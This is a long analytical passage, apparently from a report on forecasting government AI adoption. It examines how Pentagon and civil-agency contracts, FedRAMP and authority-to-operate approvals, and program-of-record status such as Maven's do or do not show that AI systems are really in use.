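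The best-known AI awards are the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. CDAO (2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or 1 percent of the ceiling, when it signed OpenAI's agreement in June.

Nine months later, that amount had barely changed. HigherGov's record of OpenAI's award, *HQ08832590012*, still showed $2.0 million obligated after a modification on March 31, 2026. By then, officials had raised the recorded potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. About 40 percent of the longer term had passed.

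The public record never showed the $200 million in the potential value field, where a reader would look for it. Dividing obligations by the recorded potential value gives 100 percent, while dividing them by the figure in the Pentagon's announcement gives 1 percent. Any statistic that relies on this field, including the shares in the Brookings table, can be wrong in the same way.

HigherGov lists the other three agreements as *HQ08832590013* for Google, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase LLC. By elimination, AIQ Phase LLC is xAI, but a search for "xAI" would not find the record. Each agreement had $1,999,998 obligated as of August 2025, which brought the total across all four to about $8 million of a possible $800 million. Anthropic's agreement could not grow much further because the Pentagon canceled it in early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

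Even the $8 million covered more than chatbot accounts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes, brief officials on their models, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future AI. OpenAI called the work a pilot program.

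The award records show four separate prototype agreements, so any further money should appear as modifications or as new awards. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* said the four companies would compete for task orders, which led readers to look for the wrong kind of record.

The obligated total was also unchanged at the end of March 2026, despite a major expansion of OpenAI's agreement in February. OpenAI signed a broader version on February 6 and another on February 27 that allowed the military to use its models on classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The second version also provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units and help staff use the system. The Pentagon may have planned to pay later or through a different award.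 In May, it reached further agreements with seven AI companies for its classified networks, according to MLex's *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight*. Money for those could appear under new award numbers.

The amounts obligated under the four awards are also a poor guide to which product the military uses. In August 2025, the amount was the same for all four companies. Six months later, Claude was running in classified systems through Palantir, while Axios reported that the other three companies' models were available only in unclassified ones. Some of the military's AI use didn't depend on the $200 million agreements. CDAO's own announcement mentioned that staff were already getting AI models through other platforms, including the Maven Smart System and an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage, a private company's AI platform.

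A larger commitment to OpenAI drew almost no attention. In October 2025, US Cyber Command gave the company a one-year award for "AI platform training", and HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows all $3.5 million of it obligated. Poulson pointed out that this was about 75 percent more than the amount obligated to OpenAI under its "$200 million" agreement. The award was too small to appear in the Pentagon's daily announcements. It is also modest evidence of intended use, because a command has little reason to pay for training on a platform its staff won't use.

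### Maven and the Army's agreement with Palantir

Palantir's contracts have far higher ceilings. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded it a Maven Smart System contract worth up to $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, citing growing demand for the software. In summer 2025 the Army signed a separate enterprise agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years.

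The Maven increase is better evidence of use than the original ceiling. Officials set the first ceiling before they know how much they will buy, but they usually need to raise it only when orders are on course to exceed it. An increase after only one year of a five-year contract suggests customers were ordering faster than planned. The increase is still indirect evidence, because officials could also raise a ceiling to prepare for demand that never comes.

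The $10 billion figure for the Army's agreement with Palantir is much less informative. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts into one, so some of its potential value replaced purchases the Army was already making. A forecaster who added the $10 billion to the earlier contracts would count some demand twice. A fall in the number of Palantir contracts after 2025 would also be misleading, since the Army could be buying the same software through fewer contracts.

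Orders give a better sense of the pace of buying. It would take about 400 orders the size of the Army's $3.2 million Maven order to reach the Maven ceiling. That order's number dates its parent contract to fiscal year 2025, so it doesn't belong to the original 2024 contract. It could belong to the enterprise agreement, though nothing in the record confirms this. One order can't show whether buying is fast or slow, so a forecaster should add up all the orders under a parent contract, quarter by quarter. The forecaster should also note which commands are paying, because five commands paying from their own budgets are stronger evidence of real use than one headquarters paying for everyone.

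### Heavy use for a dollar

In civil agencies, spending records can instead understate AI use. In 2025, GSA's OneGov purchasing program got AI companies to offer their chatbots for almost nothing. Fortune (2025) gives the prices as $1 each for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, 47 cents for Google's and 42 cents for xAI's. Each price covered a whole agency. Anthropic's offer of Claude covered all three branches of government, according to GSA (2025).

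An agency that took all four offers would have paid $2.89. If all 24 major agencies had done so, the government would have spent about $69. Agencies generally don't have to report purchases below the micro-purchase threshold, which was $10,000 when GSA announced the first of these deals. A department could therefore have given a chatbot to its entire staff without creating any public spending record.

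By September 2026, more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). At the company's normal fee of $15 per user per month, licenses for a million people would have cost $180 million a year. A spending record would look the same whether 10% or 90% of those people used the chatbot every day.

The discounts made sense for vendors that hoped to win customers who would pay later. *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, from Google's reseller Carahsoft, lists terms that included 1,000 users and added more at no cost until September 30, 2026. After that, agencies had to renew at a price per user to continue. A renewal on those terms is much better evidence of real use than the original deal, because the agency has to decide how many people need the product.

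OpenAI's second deal, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, drops the license fee and charges for usage instead, at half the normal price and with no minimum commitment. GSA had wanted the same kind of pricing for its USAi platform. Under these terms, an agency's bill depends on how much it uses the chatbot, so spending may start to follow use again.

But usage charges measure how much computing work staff request, which can differ greatly from how many people use the product. A small team that runs AI agents all day could cost more than thousands of employees who occasionally edit an email. Falling prices can also hide growth in use, because spending stays flat if an agency's use doubles while the price per unit halves.

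### What GAO found behind the contracts

One AI system can involve several contracts. GAO's 2026 review of AI purchases examined 13 AI systems at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and GSA. Those systems involved 44 contracts and agreements, signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Counting each contract or agreement as a separate system would have given more than three times the actual number.

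Three of the 13 systems, SoKat and the two FEMA tools, were no longer in use by the time GAO published its report. GAO chose the sample for variety, so this isn't an estimate of how often government AI projects end.

The review also found that officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble understanding AI prices. For the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, the Army received proposals to license AI targeting software for around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The Army rejected them because the licenses would have added more than $500 million a year to the cost of the vehicles. If it had accepted, a database search would have shown a huge jump in AI spending for software used on fewer than 2,000 vehicles. By contrast, a OneGov deal could give a chatbot to far more people for a dollar. Comparing AI spending across agencies is therefore nearly meaningless unless the products and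 pricing are similar.

The AI contract also leaves out some of the cost of a working system. Officials on Project Linchpin, an Army program that builds shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure they need to keep it running. Much of the spending on that infrastructure is for cloud computing. Cloud bills should rise with use, but outsiders usually can't tell how much of an agency's cloud spending is for AI.

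GAO's main criticism was that the four agencies didn't systematically record what they had learned from AI purchases, even when they ended a project. It recommended that each agency require this, and all four agreed. Until the agencies do this, outsiders may see in the spending data that a contract ended but be unable to tell whether the system failed, moved to another contract or was replaced by something better.

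### Which payments follow use

Repeat orders are probably the best spending evidence for systems that an agency buys in stages, because the buyer has seen how well the product works before ordering again. Orders that grow or come from new offices are stronger evidence. Some apparent repeat orders are yearly installments of a purchase that officials approved at the start, so it helps to check whether the quantity or the number of users changed.

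Renewals are useful for the same reason, especially when the first deal was free or heavily discounted. They are weaker evidence when the price is low or the renewal is nearly automatic, because many agencies don't know how many of their licenses they use. Even a renewed tool can be dropped, as FEMA's disaster-damage tool was.

The type of funding can also indicate whether a system is in routine use. Congress gives the Pentagon separate funds for research, for buying equipment, and for operation and maintenance, which covers the military's daily running costs. The Pentagon's award announcements usually name the fund. OpenAI's $1,999,998 came from the research budget, which fits a prototype. If an office later pays for the same system with operation and maintenance money, the system has probably become part of the office's normal work.

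This test works better for custom systems than for chatbots. An office can pay for an off-the-shelf subscription with operation and maintenance money before anyone has logged in. The Pentagon also has a budget category that lets some software programs pay for both development and operation from the same research account, so a system can be in full use without its funding ever moving to another account.

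Usage charges could eventually measure AI use better than any of these, if agencies publish them separately and forecasters adjust for price. A OneGov purchase may now appear under a reseller such as Carahsoft, mixed in with other software. Until agencies separate the charges, a forecaster can learn more from the size of a second order than from the ceiling on the first.

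## Security approvals: authority to operate and FedRAMP

An agency that has paid for a system usually can't let staff use it on real data until a senior official accepts the security risk by granting an authority to operate (ATO). An ATO therefore tends to come later than a contract. It is also harder to produce for publicity, because security staff have to do weeks or months of work first. But agencies sometimes approve systems that nobody ends up using, and sometimes use AI for a long time without any approval that an outsider could find.

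### How an agency approves a system

Federal agencies follow a process that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed. The Permits Office, for example, might want its chatbot to check application forms, which contain applicants' addresses and bank details.

The office starts by rating how much harm would follow if the data leaked, someone altered it or the system went down. It rates each one low, moderate or high, and the highest becomes the whole system's security category. A leak of bank details would do serious harm, which counts as moderate. An outage would only send staff back to checking forms by hand, which counts as low. The chatbot's overall category is moderate.

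The category determines the starting list of controls, which are safeguards such as two-step login, encryption and activity logs. The office adjusts the list to its situation. The vendor then puts some of the controls in place, such as encrypting stored files, while the office handles others, such as closing the accounts of people who leave.

Next, an assessor tests whether the controls work. If she finds that the chatbot deletes its logs after a week, the office fixes the problem or writes a plan with a deadline for fixing it. The authorizing official, a senior manager who is accountable for the risk, reads the results and then approves the system, approves it with conditions, or rejects it.

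The office monitors the system for as long as it runs, scanning for new weaknesses and reviewing major changes, and the official can withdraw the ATO. Agencies traditionally repeated the full authorization every three years, but many now rely on continuous monitoring instead. If an office does repeat it, the new ATO is better evidence of use than the original, for the same reason that a renewed contract is.

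### What each level of approval allows

FedRAMP, the shared program for assessing cloud services, covers only the vendor's side of a system. The Permits Office would still have to decide who gets an account, what data they may enter and which databases the chatbot can reach, and its own official would have to sign the authorization. When OpenAI (2026) announced its FedRAMP Moderate approval in April, it noted that use remained subject to "each agency's policies and authorization decisions".

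FedRAMP uses the same three categories as the agencies. The Defense Department adds its own impact levels (ILs), based on how sensitive the information is. Much of the department's office work involves controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but still needs protection, such as personnel files and some procurement documents.

| Approval | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low | Data whose loss would do limited harm, such as material already meant for the public |
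| FedRAMP Moderate | Data whose loss would do serious harm, including most internal agency work |
| FedRAMP High | Data whose loss could be catastrophic, as in some police, emergency and health systems |
| Defense IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity defense information |
| Defense IL4 | CUI |
| Defense IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems |
| Defense IL6 | Classified information up to secret |

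The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing infrastructure, grants provisional approval to a cloud service at one of these levels. The military organization that wants to use the service then issues its own ATO. The higher levels require more separation from a vendor's other customers, so a company often has to build a separate version of its product.

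News reports also mention an Impact Level 7. The German broadcaster DW described the Pentagon's May 2026 deals with AI companies as covering levels 6 and 7, and said both are for information classified up to secret. Others use "level 7" to mean top secret, so a forecaster shouldn't infer much from the number alone.

The level of an approval is most useful for ruling out uses. Staff can't lawfully put secret war plans into a chatbot with only IL5 approval, even if many of them use it for travel forms. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that IL5 covers the environment and the information a tool may handle, not whether a model is accurate or suits a given task.

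### Why a missing approval can matter more

Approval is normally necessary for lawful use on real data, but it does not guarantee that anyone uses the system. Learning that a system lacks approval should therefore change a forecast more than learning that it has approval.

In the earlier illustration, 90 of every 100 systems in real use had an ATO, compared with 45 of every 100 that weren't, so finding one doubled the odds that a system was in use and raised the probability from 20 percent to 33 percent. The other 10 of every 100 systems in use had no ATO, compared with 55 of every 100 that weren't in use, so learning that a system has no ATO divides the odds by 5.5 and cuts the probability from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

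But outsiders can rarely confirm that a system has no ATO, because agencies don't publish most of their ATOs and the military publishes hardly any. Suppose outsiders can see half of all ATOs. They would then find one for 45 of every 100 systems in use and for about 22 of every 100 that aren't. Finding an ATO would still double the odds that a system is in use, but failing to find one would lower the chance only from 20 percent to about 15 percent. A missing approval is therefore much stronger evidence when there is a complete list to check.

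The FedRAMP Marketplace lists every FedRAMP approval, so an outsider can confirm that a cloud service lacks one. Agencies may still be using a service without that approval. GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 major agencies didn't always go through FedRAMP for their cloud services, and one used 90 services that hadn't been through the program.

### Use without a visible approval

Some of this use is proper. An agency can run a pilot on public data, where a leak would do little harm. The Permits Office could test its chatbot on published regulations for months before giving it access to permit applications. Agencies can similarly use GSA's USAi platform to compare models from different companies without exposing sensitive data, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025).

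Agencies can also grant temporary approvals. Civil agencies can give a cloud service a twelve-month authorization, and defense officials can grant an interim authority to test, which lets a team try a system under limits before the full decision. Both are real approvals, but they're evidence of a trial. A forecaster who sees one should check when it expires and what replaced it.

The most important exception for AI is approval through a host platform. A model can run inside a cloud service that already has approval, in which case the security records may not name the model's maker. ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT for government, could run in Microsoft's Azure cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Federal agencies had access to it from at least January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. OpenAI got its first FedRAMP approval about a year later. An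 analyst who checked only for OpenAI's name would have missed any use in that year.

The Pentagon may have used OpenAI's models even earlier. TechRadar reported that, according to OpenAI employees, the Pentagon had accessed them through Microsoft, which had a license to the technology, when OpenAI's rules banned military use.

Finally, employees can open a chatbot on their own phones without asking anyone. This leaves no contract, payment or approval, and surveys are often the only way to estimate how common it is. Such use is also likely to fall once an approved tool is available, so some of the growth an agency reports after a launch may come from staff who were already using a different chatbot.

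### Fourteen months from award to launch

OpenAI's path to the Pentagon's chatbot platform shows how long approval can take after an award. The company signed its prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025. Staff could first use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 16, 2025 | Prototype agreement starts |
| August 18, 2025 | FedRAMP's priority track for AI takes effect, with ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list |
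| December 9, 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Google's Gemini |
| January 9, 2026 | OpenAI's first FedRAMP certification |
| February 9, 2026 | The Pentagon and OpenAI announce that ChatGPT will join GenAI.mil |
| April 27, 2026 | OpenAI announces FedRAMP Moderate for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the service that lets developers build on its models |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT Mil opens on GenAI.mil with IL5 approval |

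The security work took at most about seven of the 14 months between award and launch. GenAI.mil didn't exist for nearly the first six months. OpenAI's agreement covered prototypes, briefings and exercises, and work on a version of ChatGPT for CUI began only in February 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

A defense official told Nextgov/FCW that the Pentagon couldn't put CUI into a commercial model and had to build a separate environment. A former official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask for. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could get out. In June, an OpenAI official expected the launch in early July, but it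 took about eight weeks longer.

The FedRAMP approval in April was probably not a step toward this launch. It covered ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, while ChatGPT Mil is a separate product in a separate environment, and work on it had started two months before the approval. A forecaster who took the approval to mean that soldiers would have ChatGPT within weeks would have been four months early.

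The February announcements were even more misleading. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* promised to make OpenAI's models "readily available" to all 3 million personnel. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the product as approved for unclassified work and running in authorized government cloud infrastructure. But approval of the host covered only part of what the Pentagon needed, and ChatGPT remained unavailable to GenAI.mil users for more than six months.

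Google, Anthropic and xAI signed nearly identical agreements in July 2025, but an analyst couldn't have predicted from the award records when, or whether, their products would reach GenAI.mil. Gemini was available there about five months later. Grok took more than a year and arrived on the same day as ChatGPT. Claude never joined because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic derailed the plan, as DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* recounts.

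### Did the launch come under the 2025 agreement?

The public record doesn't settle this. The Department of War called the launch "the adoption phase of an enterprise partnership" established with OpenAI in 2025, which suggests that it did. The launch also fell within the agreement's extended term, which HigherGov lists as ending in June 2027. OpenAI signed an expanded version of the agreement on February 6, three days before the GenAI.mil announcement.

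But "partnership" isn't a contract term, and it could cover several deals. The Intercept found that later versions of the agreement added new deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, so it's unclear whether they include ChatGPT Mil. The Pentagon and OpenAI also dispute the wording of the February 6 version, and told The Intercept that the released text was a draft.

There is also reason to expect a separate contract. In June 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the project was set up to lead to a possible follow-on production agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. A chatbot for 3 million people looks more like production than a prototype, and the original award had barely grown by the end of March 2026.

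The launch probably grew out of the 2025 agreement in some way, since the same Pentagon office ran both. But a forecaster measuring how often awards lead to use should mark this case as uncertain, because counting it as a success would give a lag of 14 months for a contract that may have paid only for prototypes.

### Faster approvals and a weaker signal

According to FedRAMP's review of fiscal year 2025 (FedRAMP, 2025), final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two at the start of that year, and almost 90 services were waiting. In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new route that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. In August it added a priority track for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely.

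| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's final step | More than a year, at times nearly two | Under 30 days by September 2025 |
| Whole process for a new service | 2 to 3 years | Two-month target on the AI priority track |
| Agency sponsor | Normally required | Not required under 20x |
| Services approved per year | About 27 on average over 13 years | 144 in fiscal year 2025 |

Approvals did get faster, but neither the 30-day nor the two-month figure covers all the work that used to take two to three years. The 30 days cover only the last review, and the two months start when FedRAMP accepts a service onto the priority track. Of the 144 approvals, 131 came through the traditional route, after FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff to clearing the backlog. The other 13 came through the 20x pilot.

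ChatGPT's approval through the priority track was slower than promised but still far faster than two to three years. Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's deputy administrator, said that 20x cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks", MeriTalk reported. OpenAI planned to get Low approval by early November 2025, according to FedRAMP's (2025) priority list. Its certification is dated January 9, 2026. This was probably the Low approval, since GSA had said it expected to complete the first ones that month. The first approval came nearly five months after the track started, and Moderate followed in April, about eight months after the start.

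Faster approval is a weaker signal of agency demand, mainly because a company can now get a 20x certification before any agency has decided to use its service. Under the old route, an agency normally had to sponsor a service through a long and expensive process, so an approval usually meant that at least one agency wanted the product. FedRAMP reviews also now focus on giving agencies the information to judge risks for themselves, instead of trying to remove every risk, which leaves more of the decision to each agency's own ATO.

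Suppose that easier approval raises the share of systems with an approval from 90 to 95 percent among those in use, and from 45 to 75 percent among those not in use. If a system had a 20 percent chance of being in real use, finding that it has an approval would then raise that chance only to 24 percent, compared with 33 percent under the old figures. Confirming that it has no approval would still cut the chance to about 5 percent. When approval is quick, a vendor that still doesn't have one may not be trying to sell to the government.

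The priority track restores some of the lost information about demand. To qualify, a service needs interest from at least five of the 24 major agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. FedRAMP recorded both for ChatGPT Enterprise. For services on this track, a place on the list may be better evidence of demand than the certification that follows. But an agency gives up very little by expressing interest, especially when the product costs a dollar.

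The date of a security approval is a poor guide to which AI model staff have, because vendors can now make many changes by notifying agencies instead of asking first. Under the old rules, a vendor could wait 4 to 12 months for permission to make a significant change. That delay mattered more for AI than for most software, because an AI company might replace its model twice in that time. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 agencies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. At the end of that month, ChatGPT Mil opened with the older GPT-5.4.

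The approved product may also do less than the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says the government version doesn't initially include every feature. If staff want the missing features, they could ignore the chatbot even after their agency approves it.

### Counting the agencies that reuse an approval

The FedRAMP Marketplace also shows how many agency authorization letters each service has, including the first and any from agencies that later reused the same security assessment. In each letter, an official accepts the risk of using the service, so the count is a better indicator of real demand than the certification itself.

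The number of letters FedRAMP lists for a service may understate how many federal agencies use it. In early August 2026, FedRAMP listed one letter for OpenAI's service, nearly seven months after the service's first certification and more than three months after OpenAI announced Moderate approval. The following month, OpenAI said that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT.

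Several things could explain the difference. OpenAI's figure may include state and local employees, whose governments don't need FedRAMP. Some federal agencies may have used ChatGPT through Microsoft's cloud or approved it before FedRAMP did. Agencies can be slow to send in their letters, and a single letter can cover a whole department. And many of the million may never log in.

A count of one isn't unusual either. Agencies issued 350 new reuse authorizations in fiscal year 2025, an average of less than one per approved service, as the number of approved services grew from a little over 350 to about 500. The big cloud hosting platforms probably received a large share of those authorizations, so a typical service may well have gained none.

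A high or rising reuse count is therefore fairly strong evidence that agencies plan to use a service, but a low count is only weak evidence against use. If the count for ChatGPT rose from 1 to 12, with letters from 12 different departments, an official in each department would have taken responsibility for the risk. Where possible, it is better to count departments than letters, because several bureaus in one department may each send their own. Like an inventory entry, a letter doesn't show how many people use the service.

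## Programs of record and budget lines

A security approval lets an agency run a system, but someone also has to pay for it every year. Most Pentagon prototypes are funded only until the trial ends. Making a system a program of record is the firmest commitment the Pentagon normally makes to software. That takes a long time to arrange, and a system can be in heavy use well before it becomes a program of record.

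### What the status involves

| Element | What it involves | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A line in the yearly budget and a place in the five-year plan | The yearly request, usually with a short justification |
| Program office | Staff who answer for cost, schedule and performance | Press releases and official biographies |
| Requirements | A document setting out what the forces need | Occasional announcements |
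| Testing | Formal trials of whether the system works for its users | Summaries for some large programs |

The fiscal 2026 version of the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year plan, projected funding through 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Pentagon tracks this funding with program element codes. In 0602709A, the code for night vision technology, "06" stands for research and development, "02" for applied research, "709" for the particular effort and "A" for the Army.

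The plan's data are classified, so outsiders mostly work from the yearly budget documents, which show the codes. Some codes cover one type of squadron, while others cover something as broad as the Air Force's long-range planning. An AI tool can therefore get money under a broad code for years without appearing by name in those documents.

Programs of record typically have specifications that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, has approved (Defense Daily, 2023). But in August 2025 the Pentagon abolished its joint process for validating requirements, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. *FY 2026 NDAA*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the fiscal 2026 defense law then changed the council significantly. A program that becomes a program of record now may have gone through less review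 than one that did so in 2023.

Budget lines could also become harder to read. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants officials to manage whole portfolios of related programs and move money between them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* points out that doing this fully would require merging program lines, which Congress would have to approve. An AI program could then still be funded without having its own line in the budget.

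### Why prototypes stall

Suppose a prototype succeeds in March 2027. The president's request for fiscal 2028 normally goes to Congress in February, so the prototype has missed it. The next request covers fiscal 2029, which starts in October 2028. Unless officials can take money from something else, the vendor waits 19 months for production funding, and a small company may run out of cash first. Defense officials call this gap the "valley of death".

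Congress often prolongs the wait by missing the October 1 start of the fiscal year. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending near the previous year's level and generally bars new programs.

Many successful prototypes also have no office ready to take them over. The innovation unit that ran the trial rarely pays for years of upkeep, and the military service that would need to pay has already committed its money to existing programs. Security approval can add further delay. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that getting from a call for proposals to an authority to operate (ATO) "could be 18 months", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

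The services also tend to hold off on training and maintenance until they see a program of record, said Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Without that status, a prototype can be left with few trained users, which makes it harder for it to become a program.

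Data on how many prototypes reach production are incomplete, partly because the Pentagon hasn't systematically tracked the production contracts that follow its prototype OTAs. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, has reported that about half of its completed prototypes led to production contracts. But a commission convened by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, estimated that only 16 percent of companies in the Pentagon's small-business research program had won follow-on contracts with other government money over a decade.

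The two figures measure different things. The small-business figure counts companies, many of which were doing early research. The Defense Innovation Unit counts prototypes, and it usually starts with a problem brought by a military customer. It also leaves unfinished projects out of its rate. An office that starts 100 prototypes, finishes 60 and gets production contracts for 30 can therefore report a success rate of 50 percent, although the chance of production was 30 percent when the prototype contracts were awarded.

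A forecaster could reasonably start with a 16 to 50 percent chance that a new AI prototype will reach production, and near 16 percent if no command has agreed to take over the system. The chance that it becomes a program of record is lower, because a unit can buy a production version without a new line in the budget.

### Maven before the label

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use software to find objects in drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. According to CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner soon afterward. The project grew quickly, but in January 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the lack of a formal process for documenting its acquisition could hold back its growth, according to Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition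 Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds* (2022).

That year the department split the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and drone imagery, took on the image-recognition work. CDAO paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text-based functions.

Congress then delayed both moves by passing only a continuing resolution for the start of fiscal 2023. CDAO's deputy chief, Margaret Palmieri, called the resolution "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition" (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). NGA's official takeover slipped to early 2023 for the same reason, according to C4ISRNet's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*.

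Maven's funding that autumn made it look like it was in trouble, but in May 2023 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said combatant commanders were routinely using it. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him as saying it had already contributed to some of the country's most important operations.

NGA's part of Maven became a program of record on November 7, 2023, about six months after Whitworth described it as in routine use. NGA said the approvals took nine months of intensive work, equivalent to more than two years of normal effort. Maven's director, Rachel Martin, told an industry audience to expect much more contracting in the coming months, according to Breaking Defense's *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs* (2023). Maven was therefore already in use when it became a program of record, but some of its larger contracts came later.

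The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven image-recognition program became a program of record in 2023. That status did not cover the Maven Smart System, which displays the program's detections alongside other data. Because the two share a name, someone who looks up when "Maven" became a program of record could easily apply the 2023 date to the Maven Smart System.

### The order of March 2026

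Palantir's May 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System initially covered five combatant commands. By March 2026 the military was using the system in all of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September.

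DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that the four-page memo contains almost two dozen tasks. CDAO was to take over administering the system from NGA, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees CDAO, was to take over accepting the system's security risk. Officials were also ordered to move all Maven Smart System contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. Orders under the 2024 contract should therefore stop even if use keeps growing.

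Feinberg allowed the research and engineering office to change the timeline on his behalf if a task threatened to disrupt delivery of the system to the forces.

Probasco thinks that the system spread so fast because it had very little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly as a program of record. Her view can't be tested, but the order of events fits it. She also worries that the new status could stifle the innovation that made the system popular.

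### Whether the Pentagon met the deadline

By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed that it had done so. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that in early August, with less than two months left, an official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command-and-control software. That wording suggests officials hadn't settled the program's final form.

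From October 1, the Marine Corps extended Maven Smart System licensing to all personnel in a long list of commands and told each command to name someone to lead the rollout (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). This is good evidence that one service is committed to keeping the system, but it doesn't establish the program's status in the Pentagon's budget plan.

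Prior's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ: PLTR)* (2026), an October article for investors, treated the designation as complete but cited no document or official. In November, Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't say who was running the program. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment as director had become public in August, no longer held the job, and suggested that several other senior posts in the office were empty.

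The department may have finished the paperwork without announcing it. But one purpose of the status is to make a known office responsible for the system, and eight weeks after the deadline outsiders couldn't identify who led that office. A forecasting question about whether the system became a program of record by September 30 shouldn't resolve "yes" based on articles about the March order.

### Money and a name, but fewer results

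In 2019, the Pentagon began work on joint all-domain command and control, a plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the military services. According to CSIS, GAO found in April 2025 that the department still had no framework to guide the work and no goals specific enough to track. The military departments were duplicating one another's efforts and knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments.

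In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative, promising to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within 18 to 24 months. It planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. When the deadline arrived in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. A forecaster who relied on the budget and the deadline would have overestimated deliveries several times over.

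Unlike most of these efforts, Maven had a unit that kept using it and reporting results. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System with a targeting team of about 20 people. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the team matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That result came at least two years before Feinberg's memo and was a better early sign of adoption than any budget document from the period.

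### Requests and appropriations

A budget request is a proposal from the president to Congress. Congress usually responds with a defense authorization act, which sets policy and approves programs, and a defense appropriations act, which provides the money. News reports often describe an amount in the request or the authorization act as money the Pentagon "will spend".

Congress can change a budget request a great deal. For fiscal 2021, the Air Force requested about $302 million for its Advanced Battle Management System, its main contribution to the joint command-and-control plan. Congress provided about $159 million.

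The biggest AI request for fiscal 2027 is "AI Arsenal". The Pentagon wants close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. On September 22, nine days before the fiscal year began, the proposal was still before Congress, and James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, called it one of the department's main legislative goals, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At that point, forecasters could use the request as evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to build, but the department did not have the money to build it.

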